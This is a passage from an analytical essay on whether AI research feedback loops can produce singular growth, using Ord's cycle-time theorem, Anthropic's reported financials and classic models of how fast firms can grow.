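Most models of an intelligence explosion use differential equations, in which every small gain feeds back immediately, but real feedback takes time. Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that people barely notice them, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. But in AI research the steps can last months or years.

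To keep the steps in the mathematics, let A(n) be capability after n turns and let f be the improvement that each turn adds:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose each turn adds f(A) = A² to capability, which starts at 2. The sequence is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million, with roughly twice as many digits after each turn. Capability grows extremely fast but is finite after every turn. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², starts at the same level and reaches infinity after half a unit of time, before the step-by-step version finishes its first turn.

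To work out when each turn ends, Ord uses what he calls a *time-embedded difference equation*, which pairs the sequence of capabilities with a sequence of cycle times T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on. The nth turn ends at the sum of the first n cycle times, and capability stays level until the next turn ends. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by that date, however steeply f rises.

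Infinitely many turns fit into a finite time only if the cycle times shrink quickly enough. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 turns to pass 10.

Ord's singularity theorem combines two requirements. Growth is singular if and only if

- the sum of all the cycle times is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote paradoxes about infinitely many steps; and
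- the sum of all the improvements is infinite, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many cycles before any given date. If the improvements add up to a finite number, capability never passes some fixed level, even after infinitely many cycles. But if the cycle times add up to a finite number and the improvements add up to infinity, the loop completes infinitely many cycles by a finite date, and capability passes every level before then.

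A loop that fails one condition is not singular, however strongly it meets the other. Ord imagines a loop that multiplies capability by 2^A in every turn, while the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time. Its growth is colossal but not singular. He then imagines a loop that adds only 1/n in the nth turn, with cycle times of 1/n^1.01. This loop is singular because its cycle times add up to about 101 units, but after a million turns it has added only about 14 units of capability. The theorem therefore classifies loops by their behavior in the limit, and a singular loop can be much weaker than a non-singular one over any period that people would live to see.

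### Solomonoff's example

The best-known case of a shrinking cycle comes from Solomonoff. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, so the whole series fits into four years. As Ord presents it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. Each doubling lets these systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Both conditions of the theorem hold, because the cycle times have a finite sum and every cycle doubles computer speed.

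The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds don't need to double each generation to produce a singularity. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as those of the first generation, the cycle times are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the sum grows without limit and there is no singularity.

Ord lists several obstacles to anything like this in practice. Keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement has required ever more researchers and capital. Physics limits how fast chips can get, and factories need time to bring a new generation into production, especially when it depends on a new method.

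The need to sell something between doublings, which Solomonoff's story leaves out, also slows a money loop. Suppose each generation of machines must spend three months earning the money to buy its successor, and greater intelligence can't shorten that time. The cycle times become 2.25 years, 1.25 years, 9 months, 6 months and so on, approaching three months. Their sum is infinite, and growth settles into a doubling every three months. Any step of fixed length, such as billing, delivery or a safety test, has the same effect.

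### Doubling times can vanish without a singularity

The doubling time can shrink even when the cycle time stays the same. In the worked example with a loop elasticity of 1.2, the gain rose from 2 to 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3 over the first four turns. If each turn takes a year, the doubling times are 12 months, 10 months, 8.3 months and 6.9 months. They keep falling towards zero, but resources are finite at every date because every turn still takes a year. Ord uses a falling doubling time to identify faster-than-exponential growth, and the cycle time alone to determine whether growth is singular.

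He gives a case that could come up in practice, in which some measure of AI capability grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two, but it never becomes infinite. Someone used to models of the form dA/dt = k·A^e would wrongly infer that a singularity was coming, because in those models all growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time.

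The choice of scale matters less for singular growth than for faster-than-exponential growth. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, but a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. For example, the logarithm of e^(0.05t²) is 0.05t², which any growing exponential eventually overtakes. A measure can still mislead if it covers only part of what matters. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task. This is possible because it only means that the system now gets 100 percent of those tasks right. METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person, behaves similarly. Ord also doubts that a rise in either measure would make cycle times fall quickly, since both describe how long a system can work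 without failing, not how fast it works.

### A floor under the cycle time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short, but they cover only a small part of what goes into better AI research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably find a few improvements and then run out, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that make the training of each successor a little faster. Ord expects that process to reach a limit too, because some minimum time has to pass before an improvement takes effect.

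Once cycle time reaches its floor, capability grows linearly if each cycle adds a fixed amount and exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds the percentage case plausible and describes the phases that would follow from it. At first, human researchers drive progress and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the research, cycle times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. When cycle times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as capability nears a ceiling. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and Ord stresses that it could lie well below the limits of intelligence.

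Solomonoff's sequence shows how much the doubling time depends on the shortest possible cycle length. In this constructed table, each cycle doubles computing speed. The first cycle takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before until cycles reach that minimum.

| Shortest possible turn | Total growth before turns stop shortening | Growth in each later year |
|---|---|---|
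| 3 months | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 32-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 128-fold | 4.5 quadrillion-fold |

With a floor of one week, growth would hit some physical ceiling within months, ending the fast exponential phase. With a floor of three months, that phase could last for years. A loop that has to pay for new power stations or chip factories on every turn would have a much higher floor than any in the table, and its cycles might never visibly shorten.

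Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI developers to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of training in which a model learns from tasks with checkable answers. Repeated reports would show whether cycles are shortening and whether the improvement is slowing down. For the resource loop, a regulator would also want to know the time between ordering compute and earning revenue from it.

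### How far a continuous model can still be right

Ord keeps the continuous models despite his theorem, because a model can fit part of a curve well even if it fails later. Biologists, for example, use an exponential for the early growth of a population that will eventually run short of food. In Solomonoff's sequence with a three-month floor, the formula without a floor gives the right capability at the end of every turn for the first 45 months, during which capability grows 16-fold. It fails only in the last three months before the predicted singularity, and with a lower floor it would have held over a wider range of capability. Ord says that hyperbolic growth, which dA/dt = k·A^e produces when e is above one, may likewise fit for only a short time but over a large range of capability, and that it would also explain why progress was speeding up.

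People who use continuous models to argue that an intelligence explosion is possible tend to defend them by treating the finite date at which a model reaches infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model of this kind and, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), treats the date this way.

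Li and colleagues come closest to replying to Ord, though they extend his argument more than they dispute it. They take the same software model and replace its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as capability rises. If each improvement doubles capability, and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the model's central parameters put the next average waits at 3.4 and 2.6 months. Each average wait is about 76 percent of the one before, so the whole infinite series adds up to about 19 months on average. The waits shrink more slowly than in Solomonoff's sequence, but capability still reaches infinity in a finite time. As the improvements get smaller and more frequent, the timing approaches that of the continuous equation. Progress in steps is therefore compatible with a singularity, provided that the waits shrink as capability grows.

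Li and colleagues also study a version of their model in which each improvement speeds up research only after a fixed deployment delay. They prove that capability then stays finite at every date, however strong the feedback. Growth is still very fast if the feedback is strong enough. With a three-month delay and the same central parameters, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had reached 10 times its starting capability would reach 100 times the starting level after 6.4 months and 10,000 times after another 6.4. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

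Their proof covers a model in which all the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not apply if some improvements helped researchers the moment they were found. Ord's theorem is more general here, since even an improvement that a research team adopts within the hour has a cycle time above zero. The difference matters little if the quick feedback is weak and adds only a little to each slow cycle, as in the bookkeeping firm with two loops. But strong quick feedback could raise capability a great deal before its minimum cycle time begins to limit growth.

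The same argument applies when the loop runs through money. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, include an equation for capital K in which returns are proportional to K^ζ, with wear and deployment costs subtracted. They find singular growth only when ζ is above one and the loop starts above a critical size. In their equation, new capital earns returns immediately. If installation always took at least a month, capital would stay finite at every date for any value of ζ, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

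The difference between singular and very fast growth may never matter to a company or government planning a few years ahead. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast and left the shape of the curve unchanged. The world would then make as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

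## How much is lost at each conversion?

The formulas for doubling time depend on the gain per cycle, which the examples so far have assumed. We can estimate it by following one dollar through the loop. In this hypothetical chain, a company spends the dollar on compute, earns revenue from that compute, pays its other bills and puts most of what remains into more compute.

| Step | Multiply by | Dollars left |
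|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the life of the compute | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| After other costs of service | 0.7 | 1.26 |
| After staff and tax | 0.8 | 1.01 |
| Reinvested in compute | 0.9 | 0.91 |

The gain is 0.91, so the company's compute budget shrinks by 9 percent each turn, from a dollar to 91 cents on the first. If compute becomes 20 percent cheaper during that turn, the 91 cents buy 1.13 times as much compute as the original dollar did. After five such turns, the company has only 61 cents left to spend, but they buy 1.9 times as much compute as it started with. Compute grows despite the shrinking budget entirely because of chip designers and manufacturers outside the loop.

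The original dollar already includes the compute that answers customers' requests, so the second step covers only the other costs of service, such as commissions to resellers. Multiplying by gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) here would count that compute twice, because gross margin subtracts it.

### From capability to revenue

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and total compute spending of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. That is $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute, close to the 1.8 in the chain.

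Anthropic's ratio compares revenue and compute costs from the same six months, but the chain depends on everything a dollar of compute will ever earn. The two figures agree only if a server's earnings hold steady over its life and today's research earns about as much per dollar as earlier research did.

The ratio rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third. Anthropic links the rise to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute bill was largely fixed when demand surged, so the extra sales added little to it. A company can improve its ratio this way only until it is using all the capacity it has bought.

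OpenAI's ratio was probably lower in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. OpenAI therefore earned roughly 80 cents of revenue for each dollar it paid Microsoft, though some of that money may not have been for compute.

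**Value capture.** Sellers of AI collect only part of the value they create. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. It offered each person one payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From their answers, the paper estimates that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users receive beyond what they pay.

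Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with an estimated $14.2 billion in global consumer revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. Even if all of that revenue had come from Americans, sellers would have captured only about 8 percent of the combined total. Two of the same researchers made an earlier estimate for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), which implies about 7 percent. Neither figure is unusual for a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators kept around 3 percent of the social returns from major advances in the later twentieth century.

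Sellers probably couldn't capture most of the other 92 percent by raising prices. The median user would give up chatbots for $11.48 a month, less than a tenth of the average, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. Only a quarter of the sample had a paid subscription, and a $20 monthly charge would probably drive away many of the rest. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. And there was no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that a seller would lose customers to the others if it raised prices and they didn't.

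Any estimate that starts from the value of the work depends on the share of that value the seller captures. In the 80,000 Hours example, the owner of a chip that costs $2 an hour breaks even by capturing 10 percent of work worth $20 an hour. At 8 percent, the owner would earn $1.60 an hour and lose money. If the work is worth $200 an hour, 1 percent is enough to break even. The consumer figure is a weak guide to what businesses pay, and business customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Sellers might capture more from businesses, which can compare the price of a task with the wages it saves, but businesses can also switch suppliers to save a few cents.

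**Token prices.** Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a price cut affects revenue immediately. In September 2026, Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model had lowered the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. At that discount, customers have to buy 67 percent more tasks for revenue to recover.

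A price cut lowers the loop's gain if the price per task falls by more than the compute per task. If both fall by 40 percent, a busy server earns as much as before. If competition forces a 40 percent price cut while compute per task falls by only 25 percent, the server earns 20 percent less, and the gain in the constructed chain drops from 0.91 to 0.73. Anthropic attributes its September reductions to a mix of lower prices and better efficiency and says it preserved its margins.

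**Adoption.** Many firms have not yet found much use for the AI they can already buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. More consumers are using AI, but newer users may value it less. Nguyen, who tracks the Stanford surveys in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates that consumer surplus rose from $172 billion in March 2026 to $183 billion in July. The increase came from growth in the number of users, while the value per user fell slightly.

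Slow adoption reduces the return on a dollar of compute only when it leaves capacity idle. Anthropic reports more customer demand than its machines can supply, so for now slow adoption limits the size of the market more than it limits earnings per server. That could change quickly if capacity grows well beyond what customers are ready to use.

### From revenue to free cash

Anthropic reportedly spent $1.94 to serve each dollar of sales in 2024, a gross margin of minus 94 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported the company's forecast that the margin would rise to up to 77 percent by 2028. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had 12 percent of its revenue left after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 percent a year later, well above the 2028 forecast. Over that year, revenue grew about 14-fold while serving costs grew 2.3-fold.

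An 85 percent margin makes the business look more profitable than it is because it excludes the cost of developing the models. Ordinary software companies also exclude development from this margin, but they can sell a finished product for years. Over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions less than six months old. In *Anthropic's S-1*, the finance newsletter OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development spending as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin for the first half of the year to about 55.5 percent. The newsletter says the choice of half is arbitrary, but some charge for development seems right for a product that sells for such a short time. The chain avoids this problem because its starting dollar includes compute for research.

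Partner fees and marketing are a separate loss that reduces the 85 cents to 66, mainly because cloud platforms that resell Claude keep a share of the price. Part of these 19 cents may be compute for free users, which the starting dollar already covers. Even if all 19 cents count as a loss, Anthropic keeps 81 cents of each revenue dollar at this step, more than the 70 the chain assumes. Using 0.81 instead of 0.7 raises the gain from 0.91 to 1.05.

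Staff costs are harder to express as a fixed share of revenue because they don't rise in step with sales. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and had taken in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If an employee costs $1 million a year, an illustrative figure, staff costs were about 71 percent of revenue in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. This is the same fixed-cost effect as in the bookkeeping firm, and most of the benefit has already been realized, since eliminating staff costs entirely would save only the remaining 15 percent.

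A company that reinvests its surplus in compute loses less to tax than the usual rates suggest. Rent on compute is a deductible expense, so a company that spends its whole surplus on rented servers has little profit left to tax. A company that buys its servers may have to deduct the cost over several years and pay some tax in the meantime. The larger tax bills come when owners start taking money out.

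We can check these steps together against Anthropic's unaudited results for the first nine months of 2026. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion and operating costs of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute. After paying for everything except compute, Anthropic had $17.5 billion left, or 93 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. The constructed chain has $1.01 at the same point, before the reinvestment step.

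Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, which raises the 93 cents to $1.22. The adjustment excludes the costs of share-based pay, non-cash charitable donations and legal settlements. Excluding share-based pay makes sense for counting cash, since the company can spend the money on servers instead. But shareholders fund that pay by owning a smaller part of the company, so the higher figure includes some outside finance. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of what the loop earned.

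The last factor, the reinvestment share, is mostly the company's choice. A company that expects each dollar of compute to pay for itself has a strong incentive to raise that share toward 1, though it also needs cash in reserve for a bad quarter.

### From cash to compute

Over the long run, a dollar has bought more and more computing. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose about a million-fold, which is a doubling every two years. At that rate, if the price of a chip stayed the same, compute would become 20 percent cheaper about every eight months.

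A company that needs a lot of compute soon faces higher prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The company named this and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for donations as main causes of its return to an operating loss. It expects to use even more short-term compute in the near future (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026).

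If the short-term premium is 50 percent and half of the reinvested money goes to short-term contracts, the 91 cents buy only as much as 76 cents would at the long-term price. A premium of that size more than cancels the savings from several months of falling chip prices.

This qualifies the view of Cunningham and colleagues that a single firm can grow without much effect on what it pays for chips. Anthropic's experience shows that the price depends on how much notice a buyer gives, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's own orders moved the market price, because demand from everyone else was high too. If the loop turns faster than suppliers can plan, a firm will buy more of its compute at the higher prices charged for short notice, so shortening the cycle can reduce the gain.

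Long contracts carry a different risk, which is that the buyer may pay for machines it doesn't use. Several of Anthropic's multi-year agreements require it to pay a minimum regardless of use, but either side can leave its large agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Under a fixed minimum, if only 80 percent of the expected work arrives, revenue per compute dollar falls from 1.80 to 1.44 and the gain falls to 0.73, the same result as in the price war above.

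Hardware life matters for the same reason. Anthropic's leases for one large group of chips run for five years. If a server's earnings fall by 20 percent each year as newer machines undercut it, it earns 3.36 times its first-year revenue over five years instead of 5 times. A ratio of 1.8 in the first year then becomes 1.21 over the whole lease, and the gain is 0.61. Better software can offset this by getting more tokens out of the old chips, which is one reason algorithmic progress is hard to separate from the value of existing hardware.

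The price of compute also depends on lenders, because some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on borrowed money to build their data centres. Anthropic warns that if financing tightens, that capacity could come late, shrink or cost more (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*).

### From compute to capability

Most of the compute that an AI developer pays for goes to internal work rather than to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its compute to serve paying customers, up to about 7 percent to serve free users, and at least 66 percent for training, research and its own use of Claude.

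Only a small part of the research share goes into the final training run of a model that customers will use. Epoch AI estimated 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 2026 estimates of similar proportions for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. If the same proportion applied to Anthropic, about 7 cents of each compute dollar would go into the final training of its models.

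Experiments lead to better algorithms, so the other 59 cents of research compute are not lost in the way a reseller's commission is. The split may also be changing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably from a very small base.

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to estimate that ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.718). Doubling the compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (medium) would take about 22 times as much training compute if algorithms did not improve. The relationship between ECI and the logarithm of training compute has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, though compute estimates for models since 2024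 are uncertain.

Each further point therefore takes about 17 percent more training compute than the one before. Whether it is worth buying depends on how much revenue it adds, and there is little direct evidence on that. If each point raises revenue by 5 percent, doubling the training compute raises revenue by about 25 percent.

The return depends on whether experiments have to double along with the final run. If only the final run has to double, the compute bill rises by 7 percent and revenue per compute dollar rises from 1.8 to about 2.1. If experiments have to double as well, the bill rises by 66 percent and the ratio falls to about 1.35. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs, so even if we take the value of a point as given, the purchase could raise or lower revenue per compute dollar.

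**Better models and more copies.** Epoch AI argues that compute has increasing returns because a developer can use it in two ways at once. Let T be the compute that trains a model, I the compute that runs it, and f(T, I) the output. The argument needs two assumptions. First, running twice as many copies doubles the output, so

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

for some function g. Second, a developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other. Dividing training compute by x leaves output unchanged if inference compute rises by a factor of x^c:

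f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

A model with less training can make up for it by, for example, producing many answers and picking the best. Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c), and the first assumption then gives

f(T, I) = g(1) × I × T^c

Epoch's earlier research suggests a *c* of around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output.

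Developers can trade training compute against inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch shows that this is enough, as long as the developer can keep trading within a fixed range of ratios while both kinds of compute grow. Epoch also accepts that the returns must end at some scale, because otherwise the compute needed to write a token would eventually fall below a single arithmetic operation.

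In a loop that runs through money, the larger gap is between output and revenue. Epoch assumes stable prices, but a seller with four times the output may have to cut its price to sell it all. Suppose a price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity sold by η percent. Selling four times as much then multiplies revenue by 4^(1 − 1/η). When η is 2, the price halves and revenue doubles, which only matches the doubled spending on compute. When η is 1.5, revenue rises by 59 percent, and the gain per cycle falls as the company grows. Increasing returns in output therefore become increasing returns in money only if η is above 2 when *c* is 1, or above 3 when *c* is 0.5.

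This assumes that a better model only does more of the same work. But a model that can do work no earlier model could do opens a new market, where the old price doesn't help predict the new one. That is the best reason to think revenue could keep pace with output, though the survey of executives is a reason to expect this to take time.

### Which step matters most

The steps multiply, so a 10 percent change in any of them changes the result by 10 percent, but some steps can change more than others. In the table, the range for revenue per compute dollar is what Anthropic recorded between early 2025 and mid-2026. The other ranges are illustrative.

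| Step | Value in the chain | Value for a gain of one | Range | Gain over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per compute dollar | 1.8 | 1.98 | 0.40 to 2.08 | 0.20 to 1.05 |
| Kept after other costs of service | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.78 to 1.04 |
| Kept after staff and tax | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.79 to 1.02 |
| Reinvested | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.81 to 1.01 |

Revenue per compute dollar affects the gain most. The other factors can't exceed one, so raising any one of them to its maximum increases the gain by at most 43 percent, while Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar rose fivefold in five quarters. When some costs are fixed, a change in revenue also changes the gain more than proportionally. If revenue falls by 10 percent and staff and tax costs stay at 25 cents, the gain falls by 12.5 percent, to 0.79.

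The price of compute is the other large influence. If it fell by just over 9 percent per turn, the constructed company's compute would not shrink. But its rivals get cheaper compute too. If compute becomes 20 percent cheaper and they pass the whole saving on to customers, token prices also fall by 20 percent, and the original dollar of compute earns $1.44 instead of $1.80 unless each server can do more work. The company ends the turn with 73 cents, which buys 0.91 times as much compute as it started with at the new price. The gain of 1.13 therefore depends both on cheaper chips and on the company keeping some of the saving.

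## How does the loop compare with the growth of an ordinary firm?

Managers of ordinary companies also have to work out how fast they can grow on the money they earn, and their formulas contain much the same quantities as the loop. Robert Higgins published the best-known one in 1977, in *How Much Growth Can a Firm Afford?* His *sustainable growth rate* is the fastest that sales can grow if a company issues no new shares and keeps its debt in a fixed proportion to its equity (the owners' stake in the business):

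growth rate = return on equity × share of profit retained

Suppose a company has $100 million of equity, earns $20 million a year and pays out $5 million in dividends. Its return on equity is 20 percent and it retains 75 percent of its profit, so it can grow by 15 percent a year and double about every five years. To double every year, it would have to earn a profit as large as its equity and pay no dividends.

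Return on equity is the product of three ratios, each with a counterpart in the AI loop. Profit per dollar of sales corresponds to what a company keeps after its costs, sales per dollar of assets to revenue per dollar of compute, and assets per dollar of equity to borrowing. The share of profit retained corresponds to the reinvestment share.

Research spending complicates the comparison because accountants treat most of it as a cost of the year in which it occurs, even when it leads to a model that earns money later. An AI company that earns $8 billion before research and spends it all on research compute reports no profit. Its sustainable growth rate is therefore zero on paper, although it has put $8 billion of its own earnings back into the loop.

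### Waiting for the cash

A profitable company can run out of cash, because it usually pays suppliers and staff before its customers pay it, and growth increases the amount it has to pay in advance. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Calculating Growth Can Save a Company from Trouble* warns that this can happen even to a company with the best product in the world.

Neil Churchill and John Mullins included the delay in their formula in *How Fast Can Your Company Afford to Grow?* (Harvard Business Review, 2001). Their example is an imaginary distributor that holds goods for 80 days and then waits 70 days for customers to pay, so its operating cash cycle is 150 days. For each dollar of sales, it spends 60 cents on goods and 35 cents on running expenses, which leaves 5 cents of cash.

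Suppliers allow the distributor 30 days to pay, so the goods tie up 60 cents for 120 of the 150 days. The distributor pays running expenses evenly over the cycle, which ties up 35 cents for an average of 75 days. Averaged over the whole cycle, the two together tie up 65.5 cents. Earning 5 cents on 65.5 is a return of 7.6 percent per cycle. With 2.43 cycles in a year, the distributor can finance growth of 18.6 percent a year, or 19.6 percent with compounding.

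Small changes in timing matter a lot when margins are thin. If the distributor's customers paid 30 days sooner, it could finance growth of about 24 percent a year without compounding. Raising its prices by about 1.5 percent, without losing sales, would have the same result.

A firm that earns 5 percent per cycle on the money it has tied up, and reinvests all its earnings, grows by 35 percent a year with a 60-day cycle but by only 10 percent with a 180-day cycle.

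A more common measure, the cash conversion cycle, subtracts the time a firm takes to pay its suppliers from the total. In an example from Farm Credit Canada, a lender to farmers, a business that holds three months of inventory, collects from customers in 60 days and pays suppliers in 15 has a cycle of 135 days. The cycle is negative if a firm collects from customers before it pays its suppliers, and growth then brings in cash instead of using it up. Jarrod Goentzel of MIT cites the computer maker Dell in the 1990s as an example.

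An AI company that sells credits in advance and pays its cloud bill at the end of the month is in Dell's position, but only for the compute that serves customers. Money for research comes back much later. Suppose each dollar of revenue takes 45 cents of research, paid a year earlier, and 45 cents of other costs, paid 30 days earlier. A growing company has to pay today for future sales that will be larger than today's. The fastest growth it can finance is the rate *r* at which this spending uses up all of today's revenue:

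1 = 0.45 × e^r + 0.45 × e^(0.082r)

The company can grow by about 21 percent a year. If research paid back in six months, it could grow by 42 percent, and if every cost came back in 30 days, it could grow 3.6-fold in a year. In all three cases, the company makes the same 10 cents on each dollar of sales.

### Foley's circuit of capital

The economist Duncan Foley derived a similar result for a whole economy of firms in *Realization and Accumulation in a Marxian Model of the Circuit of Capital* (1982). He followed Marx's description of capital as money that buys inputs, which become goods that sell for more money. Each step takes time, so Foley's model has a production lag, a sale lag and a finance lag (the time between receiving money and spending it on production again).

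Duménil and Lévy, in *A Note on Duncan Foley's Circuit of Capital*, reduce the model to its simplest form. Each of the three steps takes one period. A dollar of outlay comes back as 1 + *q* dollars, where *q* is the markup over cost, and the firm puts a share *p* of the markup back into production. Capital therefore grows from 1 to 1 + *pq* in three periods, and the growth rate per period, *g*, satisfies

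(1 + g)³ = 1 + pq

For lags of any length, Basu (2011), in *Financialization, Household Credit and Economic Slowdown in the U.S*, divides the reinvested markup by the sum of the lags:

g = pq / (production lag + sale lag + finance lag)

Basu's formula is a good approximation when *pq*, the markup times the share of it reinvested, is small. Suppose an AI company has a markup of 30 percent and reinvests 80 percent of it. If it needs six months to bring new servers into use, three months to sell their output and three months to spend the proceeds on more servers, it grows by 24 percent a year. If it could bring servers into use in three months, the formula would put growth at 32 percent, and the exact figure is 33 percent.

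Basu argues that a single average lag can represent returns that arrive gradually, though the Euler–Lotka equation is more accurate when growth is fast.

The three models use different terms for the parts of the same process:

| Part of the loop | Higgins | Churchill and Mullins | Foley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per cycle | 1 + retained profit / equity | 1 + cash earned / cash tied up | 1 + pq |
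| Cycle time | One year | Operating cash cycle | Sum of the three lags |
| Reinvestment share | Share of profit retained | All cash earned | p |
| Outside finance | Debt in fixed proportion to equity | Credit from suppliers | None in the basic model |

In Marxian theory, profit comes from unpaid labour, so Foley's markup *q* equals the rate of exploitation (unpaid labour time divided by paid) multiplied by the share of outlays spent on wages. Taken literally, this means a fully automated firm would make almost no profit, since it pays almost no wages. But the arithmetic of the lags works equally well if *q* is simply the gap between price and cost.

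The fixed sale lag is a more serious limitation for the AI loop. Foley acknowledged that fixing the lag means assuming a firm can sell anything it makes if it waits long enough. He then showed that buyers in a growing economy can't afford everything on offer, because they are spending money they received earlier, when sales were smaller. In Duménil and Lévy's version, with growth of 10 percent per period, buyers can pay for only 91 percent of the goods.

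A single AI company can avoid this problem by taking customers from other firms, but all firms together can't. Somebody has to spend money before earning it, which in a modern economy usually means borrowing.

### Money from outside

A company can also grow faster than its own earnings allow if investors or lenders make up the difference. Industry Canada (2013), a government department, summarises a 1970 paper by Babcock that calls such growth "unsustainable", though the term doesn't mean that the growth has to stop. Outside money can support it "potentially to an unlimited extent", as long as the money keeps coming.

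To put a number on this dependence, suppose that outsiders pay a fraction λ of a company's outlays, as in the version of Foley's model by dos Santos (2013), in *A Note on Credit Allocation, Income Distribution, and the Circuit of Capital*. The company's own funds then cover the remaining 1 − λ, so

growth factor per turn = gain from own earnings / (1 − λ)

The hypothetical AI company that turned each dollar of compute spending into 91 cents needs outsiders to fund 9 percent of each new budget to keep it level, and 54.5 percent to double it every turn. If the outside funding stops, the next budget shrinks by 9 percent instead of doubling, and the company still has to service any debt it has taken on.

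If a loop must reach a minimum size before it can grow without help, outside money can have a lasting effect by lifting it above that size. A single investment has no lasting effect on a loop that settles at the same level wherever it starts.

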